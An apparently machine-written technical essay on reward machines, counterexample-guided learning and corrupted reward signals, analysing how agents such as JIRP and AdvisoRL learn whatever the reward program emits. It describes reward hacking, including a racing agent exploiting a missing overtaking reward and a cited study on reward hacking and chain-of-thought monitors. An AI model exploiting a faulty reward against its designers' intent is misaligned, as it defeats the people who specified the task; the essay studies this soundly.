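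In both cases without a counterexample, the agent's predictions never fail, so a long run of correct predictions is as consistent with a perfect signal as with a faulty one that the agent has learned. In the other two cases, the agent sees a prediction that is off by 150, revises its hypothesis and then sees no more failures. It cannot tell that the revision closed the gap between its hypothesis and the designer's intent in one case and opened it in the other.

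The loop never corrects a faulty reward signal, because that would require changing the program that emits the rewards. Running the loop can't leave a designer worse off if the signal is sound, but it might if the signal is faulty, depending on the starting hypothesis.

The hypothesis and the signal can also be wrong in different ways, and the loop then corrects some predictions and makes others wrong. Suppose the hypothesis predicts 100 for c after b, with or without d, while the signal gives 100 for c after d, with or without b. On the route b, c, the agent expects 100 and gets the −50 that the designer intended, so the revision corrects the prediction. On the route d, c, it expects −50 and gets 100, so the revision replaces a correct prediction with a wrong one.

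When the hypothesis changes to match the emitted reward on a sequence, its distance from the intended reward on that sequence goes from |H − I| to |E − I|, where H is the old hypothesis's reward, E is the emitted reward, and I is the intended reward. This is an improvement if the emitted reward was closer to the intended reward than the old hypothesis was.

Most agents don't start with the designer's own machine, so they can still learn something correct from the loop. An agent that initially predicts 0 for everything will learn from this signal that c alone gives −50, that b, c gives −50 and that b, d, c gives 100, all of which is right. Its hypothesis is wrong only for sequences that reach c after d without an earlier b. But the agent doesn't follow all sequences equally often, and if skipping b makes the trip shorter, the optimal policy will follow one of the sequences the hypothesis gets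 wrong.

### Where the premises can fail

The theorem assumes that some reward machine encodes the emitted reward, but there may not be one. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) studies agents whose beliefs about the labels may be wrong. In one of its grid examples, no machine that reads the agent's labels can reproduce the rewards, and the inference step may then produce larger and larger machines. In the office, this could happen if the program rewarded only stamped letters and the agent had no label for stamps, because the same labels would sometimes earn a reward of 1 and sometimes 0.

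An agent in this position doesn't learn the faulty reward accurately, so the argument's conclusion doesn't follow. But the agent doesn't learn the intended reward either. If the designer's wishes depend on stamps, no hypothesis available to the agent can express them.

Random errors in the rewards have a similar effect, but later methods can handle some of them. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* tries to recover a minimal machine that is equivalent "in expectation" to the environment's, so its target is still the emitted reward, but averaged.

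Averaging can make a signal error less harmful. Suppose the office program forgets to check for d in only a fraction p of episodes, and the episode ends at the first c after b in any case. Skipping d is then worth p × 0.531 on average, against 0.282 for the full route, so skipping is better only if p is above 0.53. If the program made the mistake in a third of episodes, an agent that had learned the average rewards would still visit d, as intended. Its hypothesis about the intent would still be wrong, because it would predict an average reward of 0.33 for an unsigned letter.

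The intended machine probably wouldn't last long in a real training run, because an agent that is still learning its way around wanders a lot and is likely to reach c too early. A defender can also point out that training runs are finite, and that the machine could survive a long time if the agent already has a settled policy of going from b to d. In the seven-step route, if b comes at step 3, four moves remain to c. If all four go against that policy, random exploration at the earlier rate of 0.025 per action produces them about once in 2.6 million visits to b. Relying on poor exploration is also odd, since it protects wrong hypotheses as well as right ones.

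The policy may not be optimal even when the hypothesis is right. In the taxi task, the agent without advice inferred a machine that predicted every reward correctly, but the agent did not reach the optimal reward. Neider and colleagues explain that what happens next in the task depends on history, a case the theorem excludes, and that a machine with no state for the pickup doesn't help the agent keep track of the passenger.

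These objections all describe ways the agent may fail to learn the emitted reward or act on it. None gives the agent a reason to prefer the intended reward where the two differ.

### Is the emitted reward the task by definition?

A more radical defence is that there are no signal errors. If the emitted reward defines the task, an agent that maximises it has done the task, and whatever else the designer intended is not part of the problem.

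The standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning encourages this view. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, calls the reward signal "the definition of the RL problem". *MLREF* (2026), a paper on designing rewards with language models, points out that the reward function is the only task-specific part of the agent's objective, so it determines what the agent learns.

The convention is useful because, as Mathewson notes, a reward that comes from outside the agent lets researchers compare different agents by a single standard. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they compare JIRP with its baselines. In some tasks, the reward also nearly matches the goal. In Go, for example, the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and winning is what a player wants. But Mathewson adds that the programmers still needed a scoring rule that a computer could apply, and the rule they chose gives different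 results from other versions of the rules in rare cases.

But both papers also use a standard separate from the reward. Mathewson distinguishes maximising a given reward from finding a suitable one, and quotes the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who write that success strongly depends on how well the signal "frames the goal of the application's designer". *MLREF* defines a reward design problem with a separate *fitness function* F, which scores the policy that results from each candidate reward. The best reward is the one whose policy scores highest. If each reward defined its own task, every candidate would be perfect for its task, and there would be no reason to search for a better one.

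For the office, let F be 1 if the agent visits b, d and c in that order, and 0 otherwise. The faulty program then has a fitness of 0, and a program that checks for d has a fitness of 1. F is also a formula that someone may get wrong, but the gap would then be between F and the designer's wishes instead of between the reward and those wishes.

Engineers act as though rewards can be wrong. Mathewson describes how Sony researchers trained an agent to race cars in the game Gran Turismo. They rewarded it for progress around the track but not for overtaking, and it learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a collision. The researchers noticed this by watching the agent and added a reward for passing other cars, a fix that would have been unnecessary if the original reward had defined the task.

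The *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton proposed, may seem to support the definitional view. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They start with a goal in the form of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, without mentioning rewards. They then impose five axioms:

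- *Completeness*: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: the preferences contain no cycles.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

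Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that the value u of a history obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and higher expected values of u correspond to preferred options. Here t·h is the history h with the step t in front of it. In the office, a step has to include the progress made so far, or r could not distinguish a c after d from any other c.

The theorem shows that if a designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, some reward expresses them, but not that the program in the office emits that reward. It also gives us a way to tell that the program doesn't. The theorem fixes r up to a positive scale factor, which can't reverse a ranking, yet the faulty program ranks the seven-step route above the thirteen-step route and the designer ranks them the other way round. When Bowling and colleagues consider the case in which one party has the goal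 and another does the learning, they assume that the designer supplies a signal that reflects the designer's preferences, which isn't true here.

However, the theorem exposes a weakness in the sceptics' argument. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the axioms exclude goals whose parts the designer can't compare or measure on one scale. A designer who can't say how much delay a signature is worth may have no intended reward function, and then the difference E − I has no exact value. One can still call the signal wrong where it reverses a preference the designer does have, such as for a signed letter over an unsigned one.

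*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes an essay in which David Silver and Sutton, two prominent advocates of learning from reward, concede that pursuing one reward signal does not, on the surface, seem enough for an AI that users can steer reliably. They suggest adapting the reward "in a user-guided manner", for instance with a neural network whose inputs include the agent's interactions with the user. The emitted reward would then depend on the user's reactions, which a JIRP agent doesn't learn about from its counterexamples.

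Defining "task" as whatever the program rewards would leave nothing for the term "signal error" to describe, but the first designer's letters would still have been mailed unsigned.

### Treating the reward as evidence

The alternative is to model the designer's wishes as something the agent doesn't know. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the true reward as a random variable and the reward the agent optimises as a separate proxy. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) go further and have the agent reason about the difference between the two. They treat reward functions as "merely observations" about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

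Suppose the programmer tested the faulty program in a building where the only corridor from b to c passes the manager's desk. The program would have worked perfectly there without mentioning d, so the agent could infer very little from the omission about whether d matters. In a new building with a shortcut, an agent that reasoned this way would be unsure whether to take it.

With the numbers above, the full route is worth 0.282 whether or not the designer cares about d. The shortcut is worth 0.531 if the designer doesn't care about d and 0 otherwise, so if q is the probability that d matters, its expected value is (1 − q) × 0.531. The agent should therefore visit d if q is greater than about 0.47, and a risk-averse agent should visit it even at lower values of q.

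A JIRP agent can't make this calculation because it has no q, and it can't infer one from the traces, which are the same for both designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their estimate on knowledge of the training environment and the assumption that the designer chose a reward that works there.

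## What do published methods mean when they say they correct errors?

Counterexample loops seem most useful when an agent starts with wrong beliefs but receives correct rewards. People who set up an agent usually know something about the task, but they forget steps or rely on outdated rules. An agent that always trusted them would never correct their mistakes. A counterexample loop lets the agent use their knowledge while it fits the rewards and drop it when it doesn't, and there is good evidence that such knowledge can save most of the training. However, each method's definition of an error depends on what it compares the starting knowledge with.

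### Advice that the agent can drop

AdvisoRL, the algorithm of Neider and colleagues, is JIRP with the user's advice as an extra input. The advice consists of one or more *deterministic finite automata*, each of which accepts the label sequences that may end in a positive reward and rejects those that must not, without specifying reward amounts. Neider and colleagues chose this format partly because people find it easier to state what must not happen than to give exact values. They add that a second type of automaton could cover negative rewards in the same way.

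The agent only considers hypotheses that obey the advice, so a positive reward on a sequence the advice rejects is always a counterexample. The agent stores the trace, deletes the advice automaton that rejected it, and infers the smallest machine that is consistent with the stored traces and obeys the remaining advice. The SAT formula enforces the advice using a variable for every pair of a machine state and an advice state. The variable is true if some label sequence leads to both states. The formula rules out a positive reward wherever the next label would take the advice to a rejecting state.

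In the office where c gives 100 after b and then d, the JIRP agent needed four counterexamples to infer a three-state machine. With the advice "b, then d, then c", the single trace b, d, c forces three states. A two-state machine would have to let b or d alone unlock the reward of 100, and the advice rejects both the trace b, c and the trace d, c. The agent still has to discover the −50 itself.

Neider and colleagues tested AdvisoRL on a longer office task, in which the agent has to visit b, then d, then b again, and finally g. They ran each version 30 times:

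| Advice: the sequence must contain, in order | Median training steps | Median inference time | Average number of inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no advice) | 454,500 | 149.0 s | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 s | 5.0 |
| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 s | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 s | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 s | 2.0 |

The fullest advice cut training steps by 69% and inference time by a factor of about 300. With partial advice that named only the final goal, g, the agent still needed fewer training steps than with no advice, but inference took longer.

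All the advice in these runs was correct. Any sequence that earns the reward contains b, d, b and g in that order, so it also contains each of the shorter lists. The table therefore measures how much good advice helps, not how well the algorithm copes with bad advice. The main text reports only that, when given bad advice, the algorithm "quickly eliminated the incorrect advice" and converged to an optimal policy. It gives no figures and doesn't describe the bad advice.

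The claim is still believable, because the convergence theorem covers it. If n is the number of states in the largest advice automaton, AdvisoRL converges with probability 1 as long as episodes last at least

max { 2|M| (|A|+1) n, |M| (|A|+1)² }

steps. The first term is the length that the agent may need to expose bad advice. It comes from the same cutting argument that Corazza and colleagues use, applied to combinations of the environment's state, the machine's state, the advice's state and a yes-or-no record of whether the last reward was positive.

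The theorem also applies to correct advice, such as "b, d, c" in the office where the program mistakenly omits d. A two-state machine encodes the emitted rewards, and the advice needs four states, so the bound is 2,592 steps in an office with 108 cells. The route b, c reveals the conflict in only seven steps. If episodes are long enough, the agent is certain to delete the advice eventually.

### Too much reward and too little

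Let W be the set of sequences that the designer wants to end in a positive reward, P the set of sequences that actually end in one, and L the set that the advice accepts. The advice is right about the designer's wishes if L contains all of W. The agent deletes the advice when it finds a sequence that is in P but not in L.

A program that rewards too little leaves correct advice alone, because everything in P is then also in W and therefore in L. A program that rewards too much can put sequences into P that L excludes, and the agent treats each of these as proof against the advice. The table applies this to an office where the designer wants b, d, c and has given exactly that as advice:

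| Fault in the reward program | Sequence that contradicts the advice | The advice | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| It forgets d | b, c | deleted | d is unnecessary |
| It also demands a stop at e before c | none | kept | the stop at e is necessary |
| It adds a small bonus for reaching d after b | b, d | deleted | the bonus |
| It gives 10 for c instead of 100 | none | kept | the smaller reward |

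In every row, the final hypothesis matches the emitted reward. If the program requires a stop at e, the agent keeps the advice but still takes the detour, because the advice only limits which sequences *may* earn a reward. A designer therefore can't conclude that the program is right because the agent has kept the advice. Deletion of the advice isn't a reliable sign of a harmful fault either. A one-off bonus at d would probably leave the agent on the intended route, but it contradicts the advice because the sequence b, d doesn't yet contain c.

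How much correct advice the agent deletes also depends on how the designer divides up the advice. If "b, d, c" is a single automaton, one reward for b, c causes the agent to delete all of it, including the correct requirement that b come before c. If the designer instead used separate automata for "b, c" and "d, c", the agent would delete only the second.

Neider and colleagues plan to add advice that requires a positive reward for certain sequences, which would make the method sensitive to programs that reward too little. But if the algorithm handled conflicts as it does now, it would delete correct advice in those cases too.

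A defender can reply that it is usually better to trust the reward than the advice, since a reward program has often been tested more than a user's quick sketch. Suppose the advice is wrong in 20% of projects, the program rewards too much in 5%, and these faults are independent and each lead to a conflict. Then only the advice is at fault in 79% of conflicts, and only the program in 17%. Deleting the advice is a good policy at these error rates, but it would be a bad one if the two rates were swapped. AdvisoRL deletes the advice in both cases because the algorithm doesn't represent how reliable the program is.

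### When a language model gives the advice

*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human adviser with a language model. For example, its algorithm, LARL-RM, prompts OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer as an expert in American traffic rules and explain step by step how to turn right at an intersection. Further prompts match these steps to the agent's labels and actions, then turn them into an automaton's states and transitions. The agent uses the automaton as advice, as in AdvisoRL.

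When the agent receives a positive reward on a sequence that the automaton rejects, LARL-RM adds that sequence to the prompt and asks the language model for a new automaton. Each new request uses part of a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the agent continues without advice.

In the paper's second case study, a simulated car has to reach intersection b, by any route, with a green light and no car or pedestrian in the way. The language model's automaton also required the car to pass through another intersection, J. After a counterexample, the rewritten prompt produced an automaton without that requirement. Although the car started with the wrong automaton, it reached an optimal policy sooner than it did without advice, on average over five runs.

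This was a real correction, since J wasn't part of the task, and the algorithm made it without human help. But in the first case study, the car must go through J before b. If a programmer wanted that but wrote the second study's reward by mistake, LARL-RM would still drop J, even though the language model's first answer would have been right.

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues say they rewrite the prompt because language models tend to get facts wrong. However, the model's answers are about traffic rules, and the counterexamples are about rewards. Suppose the reward program did not check the traffic light. The car would earn a reward for crossing on red, and LARL-RM would ask the language model to revise a correct account of the law. If the model kept answering that the car needs a green light, the budget would run out and the agent would learn from the rewards alone.

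The convergence theorem likewise implies that the agent ends up with the same predictions on every attainable sequence whether the advice is excellent or malicious, and that advice can only affect how soon the agent reaches them. Because the model's output may be of any quality, the proof covers the worst case, in which the model is an adversary. The number of new automata can't exceed the budget, so the advice eventually stops changing, and from then on the argument is the same as for AdvisoRL.

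The evidence that LARL-RM speeds up learning is weaker than the evidence for AdvisoRL. The abstract claims that LARL-RM speeds up convergence by 30%, but the case studies show averaged reward curves and don't break this figure down. An appendix compares the full method with a version that never rewrites the prompt. In that comparison, wrong advice could make learning slower than no advice, which is a good argument for rewriting the prompt.

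The paper's description of the second case study also conflicts with its definition of compatible advice. It calls an automaton that requires J "equivalent" to the reward machine because the routes the automaton accepts are a subset of the rewarded ones. But the definition requires advice to accept *every* rewarded sequence, so an automaton that excludes a rewarded route is incompatible.

Two of the researchers, Meshkat Alsadat and Xu (2024), extended the method to games between two agents in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Non-Cooperative Stochastic Games Using Large Language Models*. They use the newer GPT-4o and keep the same procedure for rewriting prompts. They report that the model "hallucinates" about once in every seven or eight queries when the reward machine has five to seven states. They set the budget at 20 queries and observed that a budget of three ran out in rare cases.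 This is roughly as expected, because if the failures are independent, three in a row happen between once in 343 and once in 512 attempts.

But they treat an automaton as hallucinated when it is incompatible with the reward machine that generates the rewards. If the reward program were faulty, a correct answer could count as a hallucination. The failures would then no longer be independent, since a model that understood the task would keep giving the same answer, and even a budget of 20 might run out. The experiments can't show this because the researchers give the algorithm the "ground truth" machine, which it uses to emit the rewards. The agents did learn faster than the baselines, over four runs in a factory game and five in a version of Pac-Man.

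### Three faults that go by the name of misspecification

People use *misspecification* to mean hypothesis errors, signal errors, or cases where the right model isn't among those available to the agent. Statisticians usually mean the last.

| Fault | Example in the office | What a counterexample loop does |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis error | The agent ignores d, but the program requires it | corrects the hypothesis, under the theorem's conditions |
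| Signal error | The program ignores d, but the designer requires it | learns the program's rule |
| No suitable model | The program requires a stamp, and the agent has no label for stamps | can't find a machine that stays right |

The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* is a clear case of correcting hypothesis errors. When noisy rewards contradict the hypothesis by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm first tries to shift the machine's output values without changing its structure. If that fails, it infers a new machine and then adjusts its outputs to the averages of the recorded rewards. If an office program gave an average reward of 90 for a letter that the designer valued at 100, this procedure would "correct" an output of 100 to 90.

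*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses "misspecification" to mean errors in the reward signal. The paper defines the true reward as one that correctly implements a written statement of intent. It trains one language model on that reward and another on a misspecified reward, then compares how well monitors work when they read each model's written reasoning. An output counts as reward hacking if its misspecified reward is higher than its true reward. Like the deletion rule in AdvisoRL, this definition covers only rewards that are too high. The researchers can calculate both rewards for every output, but an agent in a counterexample loop receives only one.

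Whether a suitable model exists depends mainly on the labels. In their paper on AFRAI-RL, Xu and colleagues prove that if episodes have a maximum length, any history-dependent reward function with finitely many values can be encoded by some finite machine. The proof gives every step of every possible trajectory its own state. If rewards take infinitely many values between fixed limits, rounding them finely enough gives a machine of any desired accuracy. A reward machine can therefore count visits to a place within an episode of fixed length, although no reward machine can count them without limit.

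However, the theorem assumes that the reward is a function of the label history, and a program that checks for stamps violates this assumption if the agent can't detect them. Wrong labels don't always rule out a suitable machine. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* gives the example of an agent that has to bring either coffee or water to an office, and whose sensor reports water as coffee. Since both drinks earn the reward, a machine that reads the false label can still reproduce every reward. If only coffee earned it, the same sensor error could make that impossible.

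### What the papers claim

Most of these claims are accurate when read as claims about the emitted reward. For example, when Xu and colleagues write that an AFRAI-RL agent can "self-correct", they mean that it can recover from an incorrect automaton early in training. But the words "incorrect", "hallucination" and "true" can mislead because they suggest a comparison with what the designer wanted.

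Two papers do compare automata or reward machines with a statement of what people want. *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2025) refines a language model's automata against formal specifications. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), language models write and revise reward machines from a description of the task.

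| Source | What the method corrects | What it counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neider and colleagues | advice and hypothesis | the "true reward machine", meaning the emitted reward |
| Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues | prompt, advice and hypothesis | the "ground truth reward machine", meaning the emitted reward |
| Meshkat Alsadat and Xu | the same, for two agents | the "ground truth reward machine (specified task)", again the emitted reward |
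| *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* | the hypothesis's outputs and structure | the environment's machine, meaning the average emitted reward |
| Yang and colleagues | a language model's automata | formal specifications |
| Creus Castanver and colleagues | drafts of a reward machine | the task description, as a second model or a person reads it |

The phrase "specified task" in the third row is the closest to an overstatement, because it equates the task with the emitted reward. The two were the same in the experiments, where the researchers wrote the task as a reward machine and generated the rewards from it. They may differ when someone writes a reward program for a practical job.

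Yang and colleagues report that refinement raised the probability of satisfying the specifications by 40 percent, and they apply the method to autonomous driving. If a specification required a green light, crossing on red would still count as an error even if the car were rewarded for it. The specification could also be wrong, but the error would then be in a rule that somebody wrote rather than in the reward the car received.

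*ARM-FM* makes the boldest claim of the papers in the table, that its reward machines can "translate abstract human intent into a concrete learning signal". A language model receives a written task and an image of the environment, and writes a reward machine and code to detect the events. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can approve the result or ask for changes. The agent then learns from the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's reward. The machine therefore helps to produce the rewards, whereas in JIRP it predicts them.

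In experiments, such machines can make hard tasks learnable. In three long grid-world tasks, the agent with a reward machine succeeded and every baseline failed. In a Minecraft-like world, it learned to mine a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made little progress. This is good evidence that the machines lead agents to goals that the environment also rewards. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also generated machines for 1,000 other tasks and found that larger models produced correct ones more reliably. That comes closer to testing whether the machines express the designer's intent, but another language model judged whether they were correct, and it might make the same error about a task as the model that wrote the machine.

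Their theoretical guarantee is that a well-designed machine preserves the optimal policy of the original task, as defined by the environment's own reward. This doesn't help when that reward is faulty. In the office where the program omits d, the preserved policy still skips the manager's desk.

If we add a machine that gives a further reward of 1 for c after b and then d, the value of the full route rises to 2 × 0.282, or about 0.565, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of the shortcut is 0.531. The agent would now visit the manager's desk, as the designer wants, but only because the machine has changed the optimal policy that the guarantee is supposed to preserve.

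## Can reward data alone show that the signal is wrong?

JIRP treats every reward as correct. A more sophisticated learner could treat each reward as a measurement that may be faulty and look for signs of the fault in its data. The example of the two designers whose offices produce identical traces suggests that this can't always work. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of that result and work out what an agent would have to know in advance to do better.

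### The No Free Lunch theorem

Their model is the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. It has finite sets of states, actions and rewards (all between 0 and 1) and a function that gives the probability of each next state. It also has an intended reward I(s) for every state s, from which the corruption function C gives the emitted reward:

E(s) = C_s(I(s))

The agent observes only the states and E. Rewards here depend on the current state alone, but this loses little generality, because a larger state can include anything else that affects the reward. In the office, the state would include which of b and d the agent has already visited.

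*Regret* measures how much intended reward the agent misses. Let G(μ, π, t) be the expected sum of intended rewards that policy π collects in environment μ up to time t. The regret of π in μ is the highest G any policy could reach in μ, minus the G of π. For a class M of environments, the worst-case regret Reg(M, π, t) is the largest regret of π in any environment in M.

The No Free Lunch theorem applies when the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and M contains every intended reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every time t,

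Reg(M, π, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π′, t)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Even the most careful policy therefore risks at least half as much regret as the worst one.

The robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower shows why. Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, where the robot bakes cakes. At least two worlds would produce these readings:

| | Emitted reward | Intended reward in world 1 | Intended reward in world 2 |
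|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In world 1, the shower reading is wrong. In world 2, the designer wants the robot in the shower, perhaps to clean it, and the kitchen reading is too high. The robot's experience is the same in both worlds, so it spends the same fraction f of its time in the shower in each. It misses 0.8f per step in true reward in world 1 and 0.8(1 − f) in world 2. These losses add up to 0.8, so one of them is at least 0.4.

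Everitt and colleagues construct such a twin for any environment. They replace every intended reward r with 1 − r and change the corruption function so that the emitted rewards stay the same. A policy then behaves identically in both twins, and its intended rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. Its two regrets therefore add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy, so at least one regret is half the gap or more. Applying this to the environment with the largest gap gives the theorem.

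The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because the class M includes corruption functions that hardly anyone would take seriously, such as one that reverses every reward in every state. Everitt and colleagues themselves don't find the result surprising. An agent that could rule out such functions might do much better, but it would need information other than the rewards to do so, since the rewards are the same in both twins.

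### How much the agent has to assume

Their main assumption is *limited corruption*: the emitted reward is right in every state of some safe set, and wrong in at most q of the other states. They also considered assuming that the emitted reward is never off by more than some small ε. An agent that maximised the emitted reward would then lose at most 2ε of intended reward per step. However, this second assumption fails in all their examples, because each has a state with a high emitted reward and little or no intended reward.

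Limited corruption is not enough by itself. Suppose an agent can move freely between ten rooms, with emitted rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and stay in any of them. No room's reward is guaranteed to be correct, but the agent knows that at most two are wrong. After exploring, it will probably settle in the room that emits 1. The data also fit a world in which that room's true reward is 0.1 and the true reward of the room that emits 0.1 is 1. Only two rewards are wrong in that world, as the agent assumed, yet it misses 0.9 per step for as long as it stays.

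Everitt and colleagues prove that with n states outside the safe set, the long-run regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n for an agent that maximises the emitted reward. Regret can be just as high even for a Bayesian agent that uses the emitted reward only as evidence about the intended one, as long as its prior leads it to prefer one state once it has seen them all, which nearly all priors do.

This is again a worst case. A Bayesian agent maximises expected intended reward under its own prior, so if it is right that faults are rare and random, it will usually do well. But it can't discover from the rewards that it is in one of the bad worlds. Everitt and colleagues show that instead of committing to one state, the agent can limit the damage by picking at random among the states with high emitted rewards, when such states far outnumber the corrupt ones. If fifty rooms emit rewards of at least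 0.9 and two of them are corrupt, a random pick lands in a corrupt room 4% of the time.

The agent needs a different kind of data to find the corrupt states. Normally it learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where the sensor fails. With *decoupled* feedback, the agent in state s receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. Some reports may be blank. Whether a report is corrupt depends on where the agent is when it receives it, and reports are assumed to be wrong in at most q of the states where the agent receives them.

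In an example with two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, q = 1 means that at most one room can give corrupt reports. If the robot is told in both rooms that room 1 is worth 0 and room 2 is worth 1, those values must be correct, because otherwise the reports in both rooms would be corrupt. An agent with ordinary rewards observes only the 0 in room 1 and the 1 in room 2. This rules out only the possibility that room 1 is worth 1 and room 2 is worth 0, and leaves the other three.

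An agent can learn the whole intended reward function in a finite expected time if it can receive reports about every state while in a safe state or in more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports about a state are wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. For the shower with q = 1, three places are enough, since the reports in the kitchen and the hall outvote the one in the shower. Under the same general condition, the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

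The bound on the learning time is large because the proof assumes that the agent explores at random. The bound is 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, taking the best route. With 4 actions, 20 states and D = 5, that is about 168 billion steps. An agent that planned which states to visit would need far fewer.

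None of the assumptions comes from the rewards:

| Assumption | What the agent gains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Some states are safe | Rewards it can rely on | The designers' checks, for example in the lab where they built the robot |
| At most q places are corrupt | A limit on how much can be wrong | An estimate of how often sensors fail |
| Reports about other states | Several readings of the same reward | A further channel, such as stories or a supervisor's evaluations |

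Whether the vote can correct a fault also depends on the kind of fault. A short circuit in the shower affects only what the robot receives there, so reports from elsewhere can correct it. The office program that omits d assigns the wrong value to unsigned letters wherever the agent is. If three terminals in different rooms ran copies of the program, all three would assign an unsigned letter a value of 1, and the vote wouldn't correct the error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without such assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every report is corrupt in the same way. They recommend their assumption for sensor faults and expect other faults, such as an evaluator's misjudgements, to need different ones.

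### Noise that averages out

Random errors are easier to notice because the same behaviour brings different rewards on different occasions. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* gives the example of an agent that must collect equipment, find gold or platinum, and take it to a market where prices vary. A *stochastic reward machine* can represent these prices because its transitions output probability distributions instead of fixed numbers.

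The paper's algorithm, SRMI, uses a bound ε on the noise as its tolerance. The agent has to know ε in advance, for example from a sensor manufacturer's stated error tolerance.

A second condition is that if two of the environment's reward distributions fit inside a single interval of width 2ε, they must have the same mean. Suppose one distribution is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1. Here ε is 0.5, so both fit into the interval from 0 to 1, but their means are 0.15 and 0.5, which violates the condition. SRMI could wrongly treat the two as a single noisy reward.

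Under these conditions, and if the agent keeps exploring at random, SRMI's machine converges to one equivalent in expectation to the environment's. After any label sequence, both machines give the same average reward at every step. The exact distributions may differ, but the optimal policy is the same because it depends only on averages. If the noise is symmetric, SRMI estimates each mean as the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards observed for that transition.

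SRMI did well in two small tasks, with ten runs per method. In a mining task, it found an optimal policy sooner than a simpler method that replayed every counterexample 20 times and averaged the results. JIRP timed out because it kept inferring larger machines to explain the noise. In a farming task where the same sequence of steps rarely recurs, the simpler method got stuck trying to collect just five repetitions. Without noise, all three methods did equally well in both tasks.

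Averaging doesn't remove a constant bias, however. Suppose that the office program forgets d and pays 1 for an unsigned letter, plus a random error spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. The designer intends a reward of 0. The average of n such rewards is

0 + 1 + (average of n random errors)

and the last term typically has a size of about 0.115/√n:

| Unsigned letters delivered | Typical random error in the average | Error from the forgotten check |
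|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

After 10,000 letters, the agent has measured the emitted reward to within about a thousandth, but its estimate is no closer to the intended reward than before. An average approaches the intended reward only if the errors have a mean of zero, and nobody can check that without knowing the intended reward.

The noise bound gives the agent one useful test. If errors never exceed 0.2 in either direction, two rewards for the same label sequence can differ by at most 0.4. If the route b, c receives a reward of 1 on one occasion and 0 on another, noise can't explain the difference.

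### Contradictory traces

An ordinary reward machine has no tolerance at all. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, show how a single faulty label can make such a machine impossible. Their agent earns 1 for taking coffee to the office without touching an obstacle, in a grid of ten cells:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
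|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | coffee | | (false obstacle) | |
| Bottom row | | obstacle | obstacle | office | |

The cell above the office is empty, but the agent's sensor detects an obstacle there. Suppose the agent picks up the coffee and moves right to column 3. If it continues right and then goes down to the office, its labels after the start are coffee, nothing, obstacle, office, and it earns 1. If it goes down from column 3 and then right, its labels are again coffee, nothing, obstacle, office, but this time the obstacle is real and it earns 0. A reward machine has to give the same reward in both cases, so no machine fits, however many states it has. (The second route in the paper passes through both real obstacles. Its labels match those of the first route only if one drops empty labels and merges repeated ones.)

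JIRP would eventually store both traces, since its hypothesis can predict only one of the two outcomes. Its search for a consistent machine would then never end. Verginis and colleagues suggest capping the number of states and reverting to the last valid machine. Comparing stored traces with identical labels before starting the solver would also take little computation.

A contradiction of this kind is real evidence of a problem, and the agent needs nothing but its own labels and rewards to find it. What it can't tell is where the problem lies. At least three different faults would produce the same two traces:

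| Fault | What is in the cell above the office | What went wrong | Emitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor | nothing | the sensor detects an obstacle | correct |
| Missing label | a doormat, which the designer doesn't mind | the agent has the same label for doormats and real obstacles | correct |
| Flawed reward | a real obstacle | the reward program's map leaves it out | wrong |

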